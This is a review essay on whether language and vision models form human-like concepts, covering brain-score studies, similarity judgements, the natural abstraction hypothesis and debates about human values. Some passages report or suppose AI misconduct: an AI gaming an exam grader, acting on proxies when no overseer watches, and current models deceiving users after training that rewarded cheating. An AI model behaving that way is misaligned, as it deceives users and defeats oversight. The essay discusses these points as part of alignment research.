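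Brains and networks may also go through similar stages. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, using magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active nerve cells and is much faster than fMRI. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For every moment around the start of a word, the researchers used the brain signals to predict the activations of nine layers, the reverse of the usual direction. Predictions were most accurate soon after the word began for shallow layers and later for deep ones. Averaged across models, the correlation between a layer's depth and its timing was 0.99.

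Untrained networks showed no such order. In Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the largest, and was levelling off by then. The 0.44 could easily be chance. The correlation also rose with context, from 0.19 when a model received single words to 0.93 when the same model received 1,000 words of context.

The correlation of 0.99 is high partly because averaging across models and listeners removed much of the noise, and it is based on only nine points. It is also weak evidence that networks share concepts with people. Any system that starts with the form of a word and gradually works out its meaning in context might go through its stages in this order, whatever notion of honesty it ended up with.

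### Confounds in the brain scores

A model can predict brain activity for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. For one dataset, the earlier study had found that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted brain activity as well as the noise in the data allowed.

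The problem was how researchers had divided the data. In one experiment, people read 96 passages of four sentences each. Brain recordings drift slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar recordings regardless of their meaning. The earlier studies had shuffled all the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets. If a fifth of the sentences go into the test set, each one has a more than 99% chance of sharing a passage with a training sentence. A model can then score well just by identifying which passage a sentence belongs to.

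Feghhi and colleagues built a set of numbers that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the other sentences in that passage. The numbers contained no language, but with shuffled data they predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in another. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers largely reversed, so the shuffled tests had also been misleading about which layers were most brain-like.

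Even with the data split properly, sentence length and position in the passage fully accounted for the brain scores of an untrained GPT2-XL. Some researchers had taken those scores as a sign that the transformer design is itself brain-like. For the trained model, those two features and static word vectors (one fixed list of numbers for each word, whatever the context) accounted for most of the score. Information about word sense and sentence structure added a little.

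In April, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version of the critique, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They add that the way researchers extract activations can favour some kinds of model over others, but they accept that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes.

Defenders had already made a similar point about an earlier version of the paper. A June 2025 entry in *Open reviews* (2025) agrees that shuffling was an error but attributes it to "a particular thread of papers". Some of the work that López-Cardona and colleagues review also controls for simpler explanations. For example, Merlin and Toneva found that part of the match between the model and the brain's language regions remained after they accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

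Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, gave the same sentences to 19 language models and to three similarly designed models trained on proteins instead of text. The match with brain activity disappeared for the protein models, but it held for the language models when Parra compressed the brain data to 50 dimensions or used other measures of similarity. This is good evidence that training on language matters. However, scores also fell by up to 0.4 when Parra removed the models' information about word order and position. Parra takes this to show the importance of sentence structure, but the same drop would be expected if position were a confound.

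The critique weakens the claim that brains and language models work in the same way more than it weakens the claim that they share concepts. If static word vectors explain most of a brain score, then much of the match comes from the meanings of individual words, and shared word meanings are a large part of what the argument for optimism needs. Similarly, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predict the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither the predictability of words nor the compression of information explained which layers predicted it best, and the match may come mainly from word meanings that are stable across contexts. But shared word meanings are a coarse kind of agreement, and brain scores seldom show which meanings match.

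### The odd one out

Similarity judgments give more detail. In the odd-one-out task, a person or model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. If the objects are a lion, a horse and a car, the lion and horse stand out as animals. If a spider replaces the car, their size and fur may matter more. From many such choices, researchers can work out which qualities the person or model relies on.

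Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. They form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to test, so researchers collected 4.7 million judgements from over 12,000 people online and fitted a model to them. The model gives each object a score on each of several dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the probability that people will group two objects together is

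exp(similarity of that pair) / sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs

Suppose the two dimensions are "animal" and "transport", and that a lion scores (2, 0), a horse (1.5, 0.5) and a car (0, 2). The similarities are 3 for lion and horse, 1 for horse and car, and 0 for lion and car. The model then predicts that people will pick the car as the odd one out about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until such predictions match the real choices as well as possible. For people, it found 66 useful dimensions, most of them easy to name.

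Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million questions to two models, both now well out of date. GPT-3.5 got written descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 got pictures. The same procedure again produced dimensions that were mostly easy to name, such as food, animals and vehicles. People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini shared 38 of the 66 dimensions.

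That count is generous, because Du and colleagues treated two dimensions as shared if their correlation was above 0.2. GPT-3.5 had 31 dimensions that matched a human one at a threshold of 0.4, and Gemini had 42. The differences also follow a pattern. People often relied on colour and shape, with dimensions for "red" and "tubular", while the models had separate dimensions for narrower categories, such as livestock. It is unsurprising that GPT-3.5 made little use of colour, since its descriptions often didn't mention any. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black.

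The dimensions from the odd-one-out choices captured broad categories well. Using only these dimensions, Du and colleagues sorted objects into 18 categories, getting 87% right with the human dimensions, 83% with GPT-3.5's and 78% with Gemini's. GPT-3.5, which had only text, did slightly better than Gemini, which had pictures. This suggests that language is a good source of human categories.

Vision models match human judgements less well when the objects being compared come from widely different categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgements on three types of triplet: objects from widely different categories, three objects of the same kind, and two objects of one kind with one of another. On the first type, standard vision models chose the same odd one out as most people 36–57% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people agreed with one another 62% of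 the time. On the third type, which only requires detecting that two of the objects are the same kind of thing, many models did about as well as people.

The gap was fairly easy to close. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one vision model to imitate human choices on THINGS, used it to label many new triplets, and trained other models on these labels. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to 66–69%. This is above the human figure because the test compares a model with the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The retrained models also improved at most of the tasks that involve learning a new category from one example, and they became more similar to one another. Two recent Google models that combine text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did at most slightly better than the best standard vision models, and much worse than the retrained ones.

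So in vision at least, ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the broad human categories, even though they are useful and a network can learn them. That is a problem for anyone who expects networks to converge on human concepts on their own, but encouraging for developers willing to add some human data.

### What makes a model more human-like

If capability naturally led to human concepts, the most capable models should give the most humanlike answers. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this with 77 openly available language models and 128 of the THINGS objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, and used its answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space. They then rotated, shifted and scaled this space to fit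 the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human space it explained.

Larger models tended to be more human-like, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit. But size had no significant effect once Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other features of the models. The best predictor was instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples to do what users ask. They cite a 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues that found similar results for vision models, where training data and objectives mattered a great deal but size and design hardly did.

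Post-training may make a model's concepts more human. Studdiford and colleagues observed that instruction tuning drew members of the same category closer together. But a model without instruction tuning is also worse at answering questions. Some of its odd answers may come from a failure to follow the format, which would make its concepts look less human than they are.

More capable models were not always more human-like. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, a difficult set of reasoning tasks, yet some open models with much lower scores matched the human space better. FastText, a collection of static word vectors far smaller than any of the language models, also did notably well. As with the brain scores, much of the agreement seems to come from fairly simple facts about which words people use together. A model can learn these facts without being very capable, and a more capable model doesn't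 necessarily learn more of them.

A good fit to the odd-one-out data can mislead. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, researchers reweighted the activations of 20 vision models to predict 4.5 million human choices. They then used each model to generate artificial choices and checked whether their method could identify which model had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the choices. A flexible enough fit can make quite different representations produce similar choices, so a high score shows that human similarity judgements can be recovered from a network, but not that the network is organised around them. Studdiford and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they allow only one overall rotation and scaling.

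### Typical and borderline cases

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make the same distinctions, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments had rated how typical each item was.

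The researchers first sorted each model's representations of the items into clusters and compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average across more than 40 models was about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, scoring as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. The researchers then compared how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT, which is still modest.

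They also argue that models and people organise categories for different purposes. For any way of dividing items into categories, they calculate

L = bits needed to name an item's category + β × spread within categories

where the spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets how much it counts. Dividing eight items into two groups of four costs one bit, for instance, and finer divisions cost more but leave less spread. The models' own clusters had a lower L than the human categories, from which Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information efficiently, while people keep a richer and less tidy set of distinctions.

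This last argument is weak. The clustering method they used, k-means, looks for the clusters with the least spread, and they measured spread in the model's own space. Human categories were bound to have more spread, because nobody chose them to fit that space. The finding about typicality is more important, though it too may depend on the method, because the figures come largely from each model's input layer, which represents words before the model has done any processing. Du and colleagues found that the way similarity is measured can matter a lot. One model's similarity judgements had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones when they asked it directly, but only 0.42 when they compared its activations. For another model, the two methods gave almost the same result.

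Other evidence suggests that networks and people agree less on less clear cases. Studdiford and colleagues found that models were more human-like on objects that people consider typical of their category, and less so on words with several meanings. Similarly, a network could agree with people that a thief who denies the theft is lying, but disagree with them about whether flattery is dishonest.

### Emotional and moral concepts

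Nearly all this evidence is about objects and ordinary sentences. Human values are more abstract, so agreement about robins and cars might not carry over to cruelty or fairness. The research closest to values has mixed results.

Language models match people fairly well on words for feelings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models. In the 2023 preprint of this work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people on qualities such as emotion, and much less on how things smell, move or feel to the touch. This helps the case for optimism, since a concept like "honest" depends more on what people think and feel than on any physical sensation. Studdiford and colleagues repeated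 their analysis with 213 emotion words, and instruction tuning was again an important predictor of a human-like result.

Models match people less closely on how words are used in conversation. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence were close to the students', but the two agreed less about which sentences were similar to each other. Agreement was weakest for idioms and recent slang and strongest for plain and emotional sentences. Three of Google's Gemma models, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern, so size did not help. The size of the gap is hard to judge because the students'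 agreement with each other varied. Random halves of the student group agreed at 0.95–1.00 in the first of two rounds but at 0.75–0.85 in the second, a level GPT-4 nearly matched.

Brain recordings show a similar weakness. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the sentences for which GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses poorly tended to involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training in these areas improved the predictions, so the gap was at least partly due to what the model had learned. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and current models are much better at social reasoning, but their predictions of brain responses may not have improved as much.

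The experiments use narrow tasks as well as narrow concepts. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review of the field, notes that participants mostly read or listen to stories. Few studies record the brain during real conversation, in which people decide what to reveal and what to believe.

Only one of the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues review used brain recordings of people making moral judgements. In that study, Meek and colleagues trained small language models on either the recordings or ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Neither kind of training reliably made the models more like the brain or better at moral questions. All the models were related to BERT, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems. No study has compared moral concepts in networks and people on a scale close to the millions of judgements about objects.

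## Natural abstractions, and whether human values are among them

Researchers have little direct evidence about how networks represent values, so the case that networks and people share them relies heavily on theory. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to explain why very different minds would form the same concepts. If it is right, it should also help researchers predict which concepts they will share.

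### Wentworth's hypothesis

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems find and use roughly the same summaries.

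*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of this work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. Noise soon obscures the effects of the cat's individual hairs moving, so the mouse can ignore those movements, but the cat's position and direction still matter several metres away. Most other animals that had to respond to the cat would need the same two facts, whatever their brains were like.

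Information that matters at a distance usually shows up in many places at once. For example, the rotation rate of a gear can be calculated from the speed of any small patch and its distance from the axis. A patch 2 cm from the axis that moves at 10 cm per second gives 10 / 2 = 5 radians per second, and a patch 4 cm from the axis that moves at 20 cm per second gives the same rate. The jiggling of one atom, however, leaves no trace on the far side of the gear. Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions consist of information repeated across a system in the way the rotation rate is.

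The hypothesis allows minds to lack natural concepts they have never needed. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one after a few snowfalls. Wentworth expects that people can learn most new concepts that AI systems come up with, except those too large to fit in a human brain.

The speed at which children learn words is some evidence for natural abstractions. There are 2^1000 ways to divide 1,000 objects into those that belong to a category and those that don't. Each labelled example ("this is a dog", "that isn't") rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so a child with no prior expectations might need 1,000 examples. Children need only a handful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer in *Natural Latents* that a child must do nearly all the work of finding candidate categories before hearing the word. But children share a brain design with the adults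 who teach them, so their success is weaker evidence about minds built differently.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

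The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice. The chance of two heads is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34, more than the 0.25 one would expect if the flips were independent. The flips are independent once we know the kind of coin, so the kind of coin satisfies mediation. With the first kind, for instance, the chance of two heads is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

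The kind of coin fails redundancy for single flips, because one head still leaves a 20% chance that the coin usually lands tails. A batch of 100 flips gives much stronger evidence, because each head multiplies the odds that the coin usually lands heads by four, and each tail divides them by four. A typical batch from a coin that usually lands heads has 80 heads and 20 tails, which gives odds of 4^60 to 1, or about 10^36 to 1. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent for two long batches but not for two single flips. In general, a natural latent is something you can learn from any large enough part of a system.

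Similarly, any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a good estimate of the gas's temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem gives a condition for translating between two agents' concepts. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two batches of flips, but Alice explains the connection between the batches by the kind of coin, while Bob might explain it by how the metal is distributed, or by something Alice has never heard of. As long as Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, it determines Alice's. Either batch alone is enough to identify the kind of coin, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the two batches have in common, so it must also identify the kind of coin.

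Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, since knowing it leaves nothing about that batch to explain, or he could use the whole second batch. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her latent can be recovered from either batch alone.

The theorem still works when its conditions hold only roughly. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. The two answers nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about Carol's answer, or about 0.12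 bits.

In the AI case, a person takes Alice's place and an AI takes Bob's. The AI's concepts may be far richer than the person's, but if the human concept is a natural latent, the AI's concepts determine it. Whether "honest" is a natural latent depends on how people behave. If witnesses were always either truthful or deceitful throughout their testimony, we could tell which from any long stretch of it, and honesty would behave much like the kind of coin. A witness who is frank about money and evasive about family is harder to summarise, because the two parts of the testimony support different conclusions.

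### What the theorems leave open

Chan and colleagues published their review two and a half years before this theorem, which addresses some of their criticisms. They complained that the results of the time were mostly about infinite limits. An early one, the telephone theorem, shows that information passed along a chain, as in the children's game, is in the long run either conserved perfectly or lost. But most useful concepts have a limited reach. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The newer theorem needs only two ordinary parts of the world, and it quantifies the error.

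Their objection about encoding still stands. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, which is why cryptographers use them. A message scrambled by such a function contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who needs to read it. Similarly, an AI's concepts could determine the human concept of honesty even if translating them into that concept would take longer than anyone could wait. Optimists need a translation that developers can carry out, and the theorem does not guarantee one.

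The results also depend on how one divides the world into parts. For example, two particles might always stay close together, both on the left of a wall or both on the right. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side counts as redundant information. If the pair is instead described by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint shows the side, so that information is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on some division, which is easy to accept for batches of coin flips but harder for something like a friendship.

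A further gap, which matters more for values, is that two minds can divide the same information into different concepts. Any patch of the gear reveals its temperature as well as its speed, so the natural latent is the pair of them. But one mind could think in terms of speed and temperature, and another in terms of two mixtures, such as speed plus temperature and speed minus temperature. The mathematics treats these as equivalent because they contain the same information. Wentworth believes most minds would choose the unmixed quantities, but Chan and colleagues point out that no theorem shows this, and the 2025 paper doesn't supply one.

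No theorem shows that real learners will find natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give sensible reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for how two parts of the world are related, which should suit a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be worked out from either part alone, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Chan and colleagues advise readers to base their opinion of the hypothesis on examples and experiments, and to give the theorems little weight. That still seems right, so the case for the hypothesis depends largely on the mixed evidence from comparing networks with one another and with people.

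### Using a concept and modelling the people who use it

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that whatever was going on inside GPT-3 was very likely "incredibly alien". Wentworth takes him to expect that AI systems will have concepts fundamentally unlike human ones, at least where it matters. If that were true, Wentworth says, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because an AI told to keep humans around would act on its own nearest category and might replace people with something else in that category that needed fewer resources. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about this.

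One commenter argued that language models can already discuss human concepts, so a smarter system could surely do so too, whatever its own concepts were like. Wentworth answered with a thought experiment about an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people, because people are made of fields, and it can predict every word they will say about honesty or marriage. But it uses none of those categories in its own reasoning, so anyone giving it an instruction would have to specify it in terms of fields.

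The example shows the difference between using a concept and modelling other people's use of it. An anthropologist may know exactly which foods a community considers unclean and still choose her own lunch by price and taste.

The commenter replied that physicists can still solve school mechanics problems without using relativity, so the AI could switch to human concepts when it needed them. Wentworth, now playing devil's advocate, asked why it would do so. He argued that to pass an exam, it could work out which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points. The commenter asked why anyone should care if the results were just as good. Wentworth answered that the goal has to be expressed in some set of concepts. If people ask the system to run a company "in a way that we would accept", the outcome depends on which patterns in the fields count as the company and which count as accepting.

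Another participant said this would cause trouble when the system acts with no real overseer watching. If an overseer is present, the system can predict that person's reactions, and its strange concepts do no harm. Without one, there are no reactions to predict, so the system relies on whatever it learned to track in training, which might be the overseer's judgement or the sound waves in one corner of a room. Tests on held-out data would not reveal which, because the two are correlated in that data as well.

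A sceptic in the same thread objected that a system trained on huge amounts of English constantly practises extracting people's opinions from its model of them, and so should learn a reliable translation. This is a strong reply for language models. The sound-wave story needs a system that tracks physical details of the rooms where people wrote their texts, which would do little to help it predict text. Wentworth himself doesn't expect anyone to build the quantum-field AI.

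### Whether better prediction needs different concepts

No real system could compute the world's quantum fields, so every real system needs summaries. The best summaries for a very powerful system may still differ from the human ones. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that human concepts come with a certain amount of prediction error, and that a system with much lower error would have to use different concepts. The commenter compares human concepts to those of a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because there are evil people in it, and that the solution is to replace them with good people. An adult can follow this reasoning and still consider it useless for understanding politics. A powerful AI might regard adult human concepts the same way.

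The same commenter expects very powerful AIs to agree with one another. This possibility is awkward for optimists because their first premise would be true but their second false. The pressure towards accuracy that makes networks' concepts converge would also move the networks beyond the concepts that people use.

A comment on *The Plan 2025 Update*, a later post about the same line of research, suggests why human concepts might not be the best available. Methanol freezes at −98°C. A simulation of the molecules gives the right figure, but nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C. An explanation would involve more interacting causes than a person can keep in mind, so people don't try to give one. Human explanations may therefore be simple partly because human minds are limited, and a larger mind would not have to share those limits.

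Natural latents give only partial protection here, because the translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts of the world, though they may disagree about everything else. A human concept is therefore safest where human predictions are already good. People can predict how a warm room will behave about as well as any AI needs to, but they are much worse at predicting what a politician will do after ten years in power.

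The history of science suggests that some concepts survive when a better theory arrives, while others are dropped. Chemists who learned that water is H₂O kept the concept of water, and Newton's gravity survives as a special case of Einstein's. But chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. Honesty seems more like water than phlogiston, because knowing whether a person is honest helps predict what they will say next, even for someone with a much better theory of why they say it. The objection could still apply, though, if a better theory split honesty into several parts, because the system might then have no reason to group them together as people do.

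This need not be fatal. Another participant pointed out that an AI that has all of our concepts and many others could still understand from a fairly short description what people want. The danger comes when the description is very long in the AI's own terms. Wentworth considers that the more realistic version of the worry, because a long description leaves more room for mistakes when developers try to instil it.

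### What "human values" could mean

Human values are a harder case than water, partly because the phrase has several meanings. A manager might tell friends that honesty matters more than anything, yet lie to colleagues whenever it is convenient. Her stated value is honesty, but her choices reveal that she prefers an easy life. If she thought about it carefully for a long time, she might endorse something different from both, such as telling the truth except where it would humiliate someone. Developers who want an AI to act on human values presumably don't mean the values people reveal through their choices, and may not mean the values people state either.

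A system that predicts people has reasons to represent all three. Revealed preferences predict what the manager will do on Monday. Stated values predict what she will say about it, and they also affect what she does, since people act partly on how they see themselves. One participant in the discussion argues that even reflective values are useful for prediction. A teacher can better predict students' mistakes on a maths problem if she knows the right answer. Similarly, someone who knows what a person is struggling to express can better predict how that person will try to say it. People's values also change in fairly regular ways, and the participant reports having a good idea of what a young cousin will come to care about.

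The analogy with maths assumes that there is a right answer for people to approach. A critic replied that even one person's stated wants don't form a coherent system that extends to unfamiliar circumstances, and neither do the values that person would endorse after reflection. If the manager's conclusions would depend on which book she read first, a predictor would need to represent several possible conclusions, and none of them would be "her values".

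Her behaviour can't settle the matter either, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. Suppose R measures how much an agent values each action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest R behaves exactly like one that values actions by −R and always picks the action it values least. Nobody would seriously interpret a person the second way, but milder versions of the problem are real. Someone who drives to work every day takes a small risk of death. She may value survival above all but misjudge small risks, or she may judge the risk well and accept it to save time. A participant in the thread concludes that the facts alone never determine a person's values, so some interpretation is always needed. Another replies that evolution and brain science give extra evidence about what people want. That evidence does narrow the options, and an AI trained on human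 writing also learns which interpretations people find reasonable.

### The ingredients of values and the recipe

Wentworth has clarified that his 2020 estimate of about 70%, which is often misread, covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He later raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between distant cultures.

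Two people can share the concepts of candour and kindness but weigh them differently. Suppose they agree that the blunt truth about a friend's novel scores 1 for candour and 0.2 for kindness, and that a white lie scores 0.2 and 0.9. If one person gives candour a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, and the other does the reverse, the first will prefer the blunt truth and the second will prefer the white lie.

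| | Blunt truth | White lie |
|---|---|---|
| Candour 0.7, kindness 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Candour 0.3, kindness 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Two people who weigh candour and kindness differently can choose opposite actions while agreeing on all the facts and on what the words mean. An AI could share both concepts with them and still have no grounds for picking either set of weights. This is the same gap that the theorems leave about mixed quantities. Even if candour and kindness were both perfect natural latents, the mathematics would give no reason to prefer one mixture of them over another.

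For many purposes the ingredients are enough. For example, developers who want a system to report its mistakes need it to have the concepts of a mistake and a report, but they can decide for themselves how much weight to give candour. Wentworth's correction is a stronger objection to the hope that an AI could find the right weights on its own and then act for everyone. It also makes cultural disagreement seem less threatening in one respect, because people who argue about how far liberty should give way to safety usually share some idea of what liberty is, or they would struggle to have the argument.

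### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth's post the day after it appeared, with a more moderate view than the remark about GPT-3 suggests. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more mismatch in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Things are easy only relative to a mind that finds some things an effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them.

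Yudkowsky writes, "Corrigibility and actual human values are both heavily reflective concepts." Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Others in the discussion explained why human values are reflective. Much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free of pain, and most people want some control over their own future. By contrast, the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the world hardly refers to the robot's own internals.

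People tend not to notice when a concept is reflective, because they take its boundary to be a feature of the world. Being funny, for example, seems to be a property of a joke, just as being heavy is a property of a stone. If Yudkowsky is right, people agree about such concepts largely because their minds are built alike, so their agreement is a poor guide to whether an AI would agree with them.

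"Honest" is a mixed case. Whether a speaker believes what she says depends on her mind, not the judge's, so any observer who models her well can judge this correctly. But honesty in a fuller sense also excludes misleading omissions, and deciding what a speaker may leave out depends on what a listener would find relevant, obvious or too complicated to follow. These judgements are reflective. An AI might therefore agree with people about plain lies but disagree about whether a 400-page contract that discloses everything is honest.

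The most direct counter-argument is that predicting anything closely connected to people requires modelling their internals, because human behaviour depends on those internals just as human values do. People act enough like agents with goals that treating them as such is an efficient way to predict them, so one participant in the discussion expects a good predictor to represent values as fairly explicit variables. A different reply is that a reflective concept becomes an ordinary one when it specifies whose mind it refers to. "Easy to understand" has no meaning for a mind without effort, but such a mind could still study what is easy for a human to understand, as an alien biologist might, because that is a fact about humans.

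Wentworth gave his own answer about a year and a half later. He found it obvious that an AI would not use a concept like "easy to understand" internally as people do. He thought "easy for humans to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he was not confident of that. He accepted that an AI would use this concept very differently than a person does.

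By this point Yudkowsky and Wentworth are fairly close. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to think that an AI won't apply human reflective concepts to itself, but a much weaker reason to think that it will lack a model of them. Language models agree with people on emotion words despite never having had a human body or a childhood, which supports the view that an AI can model such concepts. The models may have only an outsider's knowledge, like an anthropologist's knowledge of unclean food. That would still give developers something to aim at, and Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether they can reliably aim a system at anything. Wentworth says he doesn't expect ordinary training to make that possible either.

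### Whether models have found a natural abstraction of good

Some people think recent models have gone beyond an outsider's knowledge of human morality. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad, an AI safety researcher who works on tools for formally verifying software, debates this with a sceptical opponent. He holds that somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and "grokked" what it means to be good. In machine learning, to grok something is to move fairly suddenly from imitating examples to grasping the pattern behind them.

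He has changed his mind about this twice. Until 2012 he believed that a mind superhuman in every field would be superhuman at morality too. He later concluded from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered board games without any moral understanding, that a mind can be good at strategy without being good at morality. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that in practice the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and then correcting them by finding more coherent explanations. If he is right, this correction would improve an AI's values rather than make them alien, as other people fear.

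The opponent denies that any human or machine has found a natural abstraction of good. In the opponent's view, people reason tolerably well about moral questions close to everyday experience but fail badly on others. Finding such an abstraction would help with questions such as abortion, embryo selection and extreme concentrations of power, but the opponent sees no sign that language models are helping.

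Davidad responded to the challenge on abortion by saying that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. The opponent answered that many people do see moral weight in the first weeks, and that viability is a strange dividing line, since most babies could not survive without their parents either. Davidad conceded some of this. Two thoughtful people who had never used a language model might have had much the same exchange, which is mild evidence for the opponent.

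When the opponent asked what this abstraction of good is like, davidad described a cycle of four phases: becoming open to new information, taking it in, settling on a plan, and acting. On this account, good behaviour comes from a sound decision process, not from a list of outcomes. But a competent fraudster goes through the same four phases. Davidad also says that the abstraction is fundamentally about behaving well among many parties with different interests. That is closer to what people mean by "good", but it again raises the question of how to weigh those interests.

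His evidence is hard for others to check. He says that he regained his confidence by talking to models about the subject, and that people with over 1,000 hours of such experience can judge a new model in about two hours. He thinks question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the quality at all. The opponent replies that long conversations change the person as much as they inform him, and that the people who keep talking to models are the ones who like the answers. The opponent adds that models asked in a neutral setting give contradictory moral answers that depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

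Davidad agrees that models often deceive their users. He attributes this partly to instructions that set an adversarial tone and partly to training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. He says that a calculus student who has grasped differentiation still makes mistakes in an exam, but different ones from a student who has memorised rules, and improves faster with practice. This point is fair, and it suggests an experiment that neither of them proposes. If recent models have grasped something general, their moral errors should differ from those of older models and decrease after training on a few unrelated examples.

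The definition of a natural latent suggests another test, since it implies that a natural concept of good should be recoverable from any large enough portion of the evidence. Researchers could train one model on the moral writings of half the world's traditions and a second on the other half, then compare their verdicts on cases that neither half discusses. The traditions' own agreements may hint at the result. They agree widely that killing a neighbour for his cattle is wrong, but much less about early abortion or what people owe to strangers. If the models followed the same pattern, the natural part of "good" would cover the clear cases and leave out many disputed ones.

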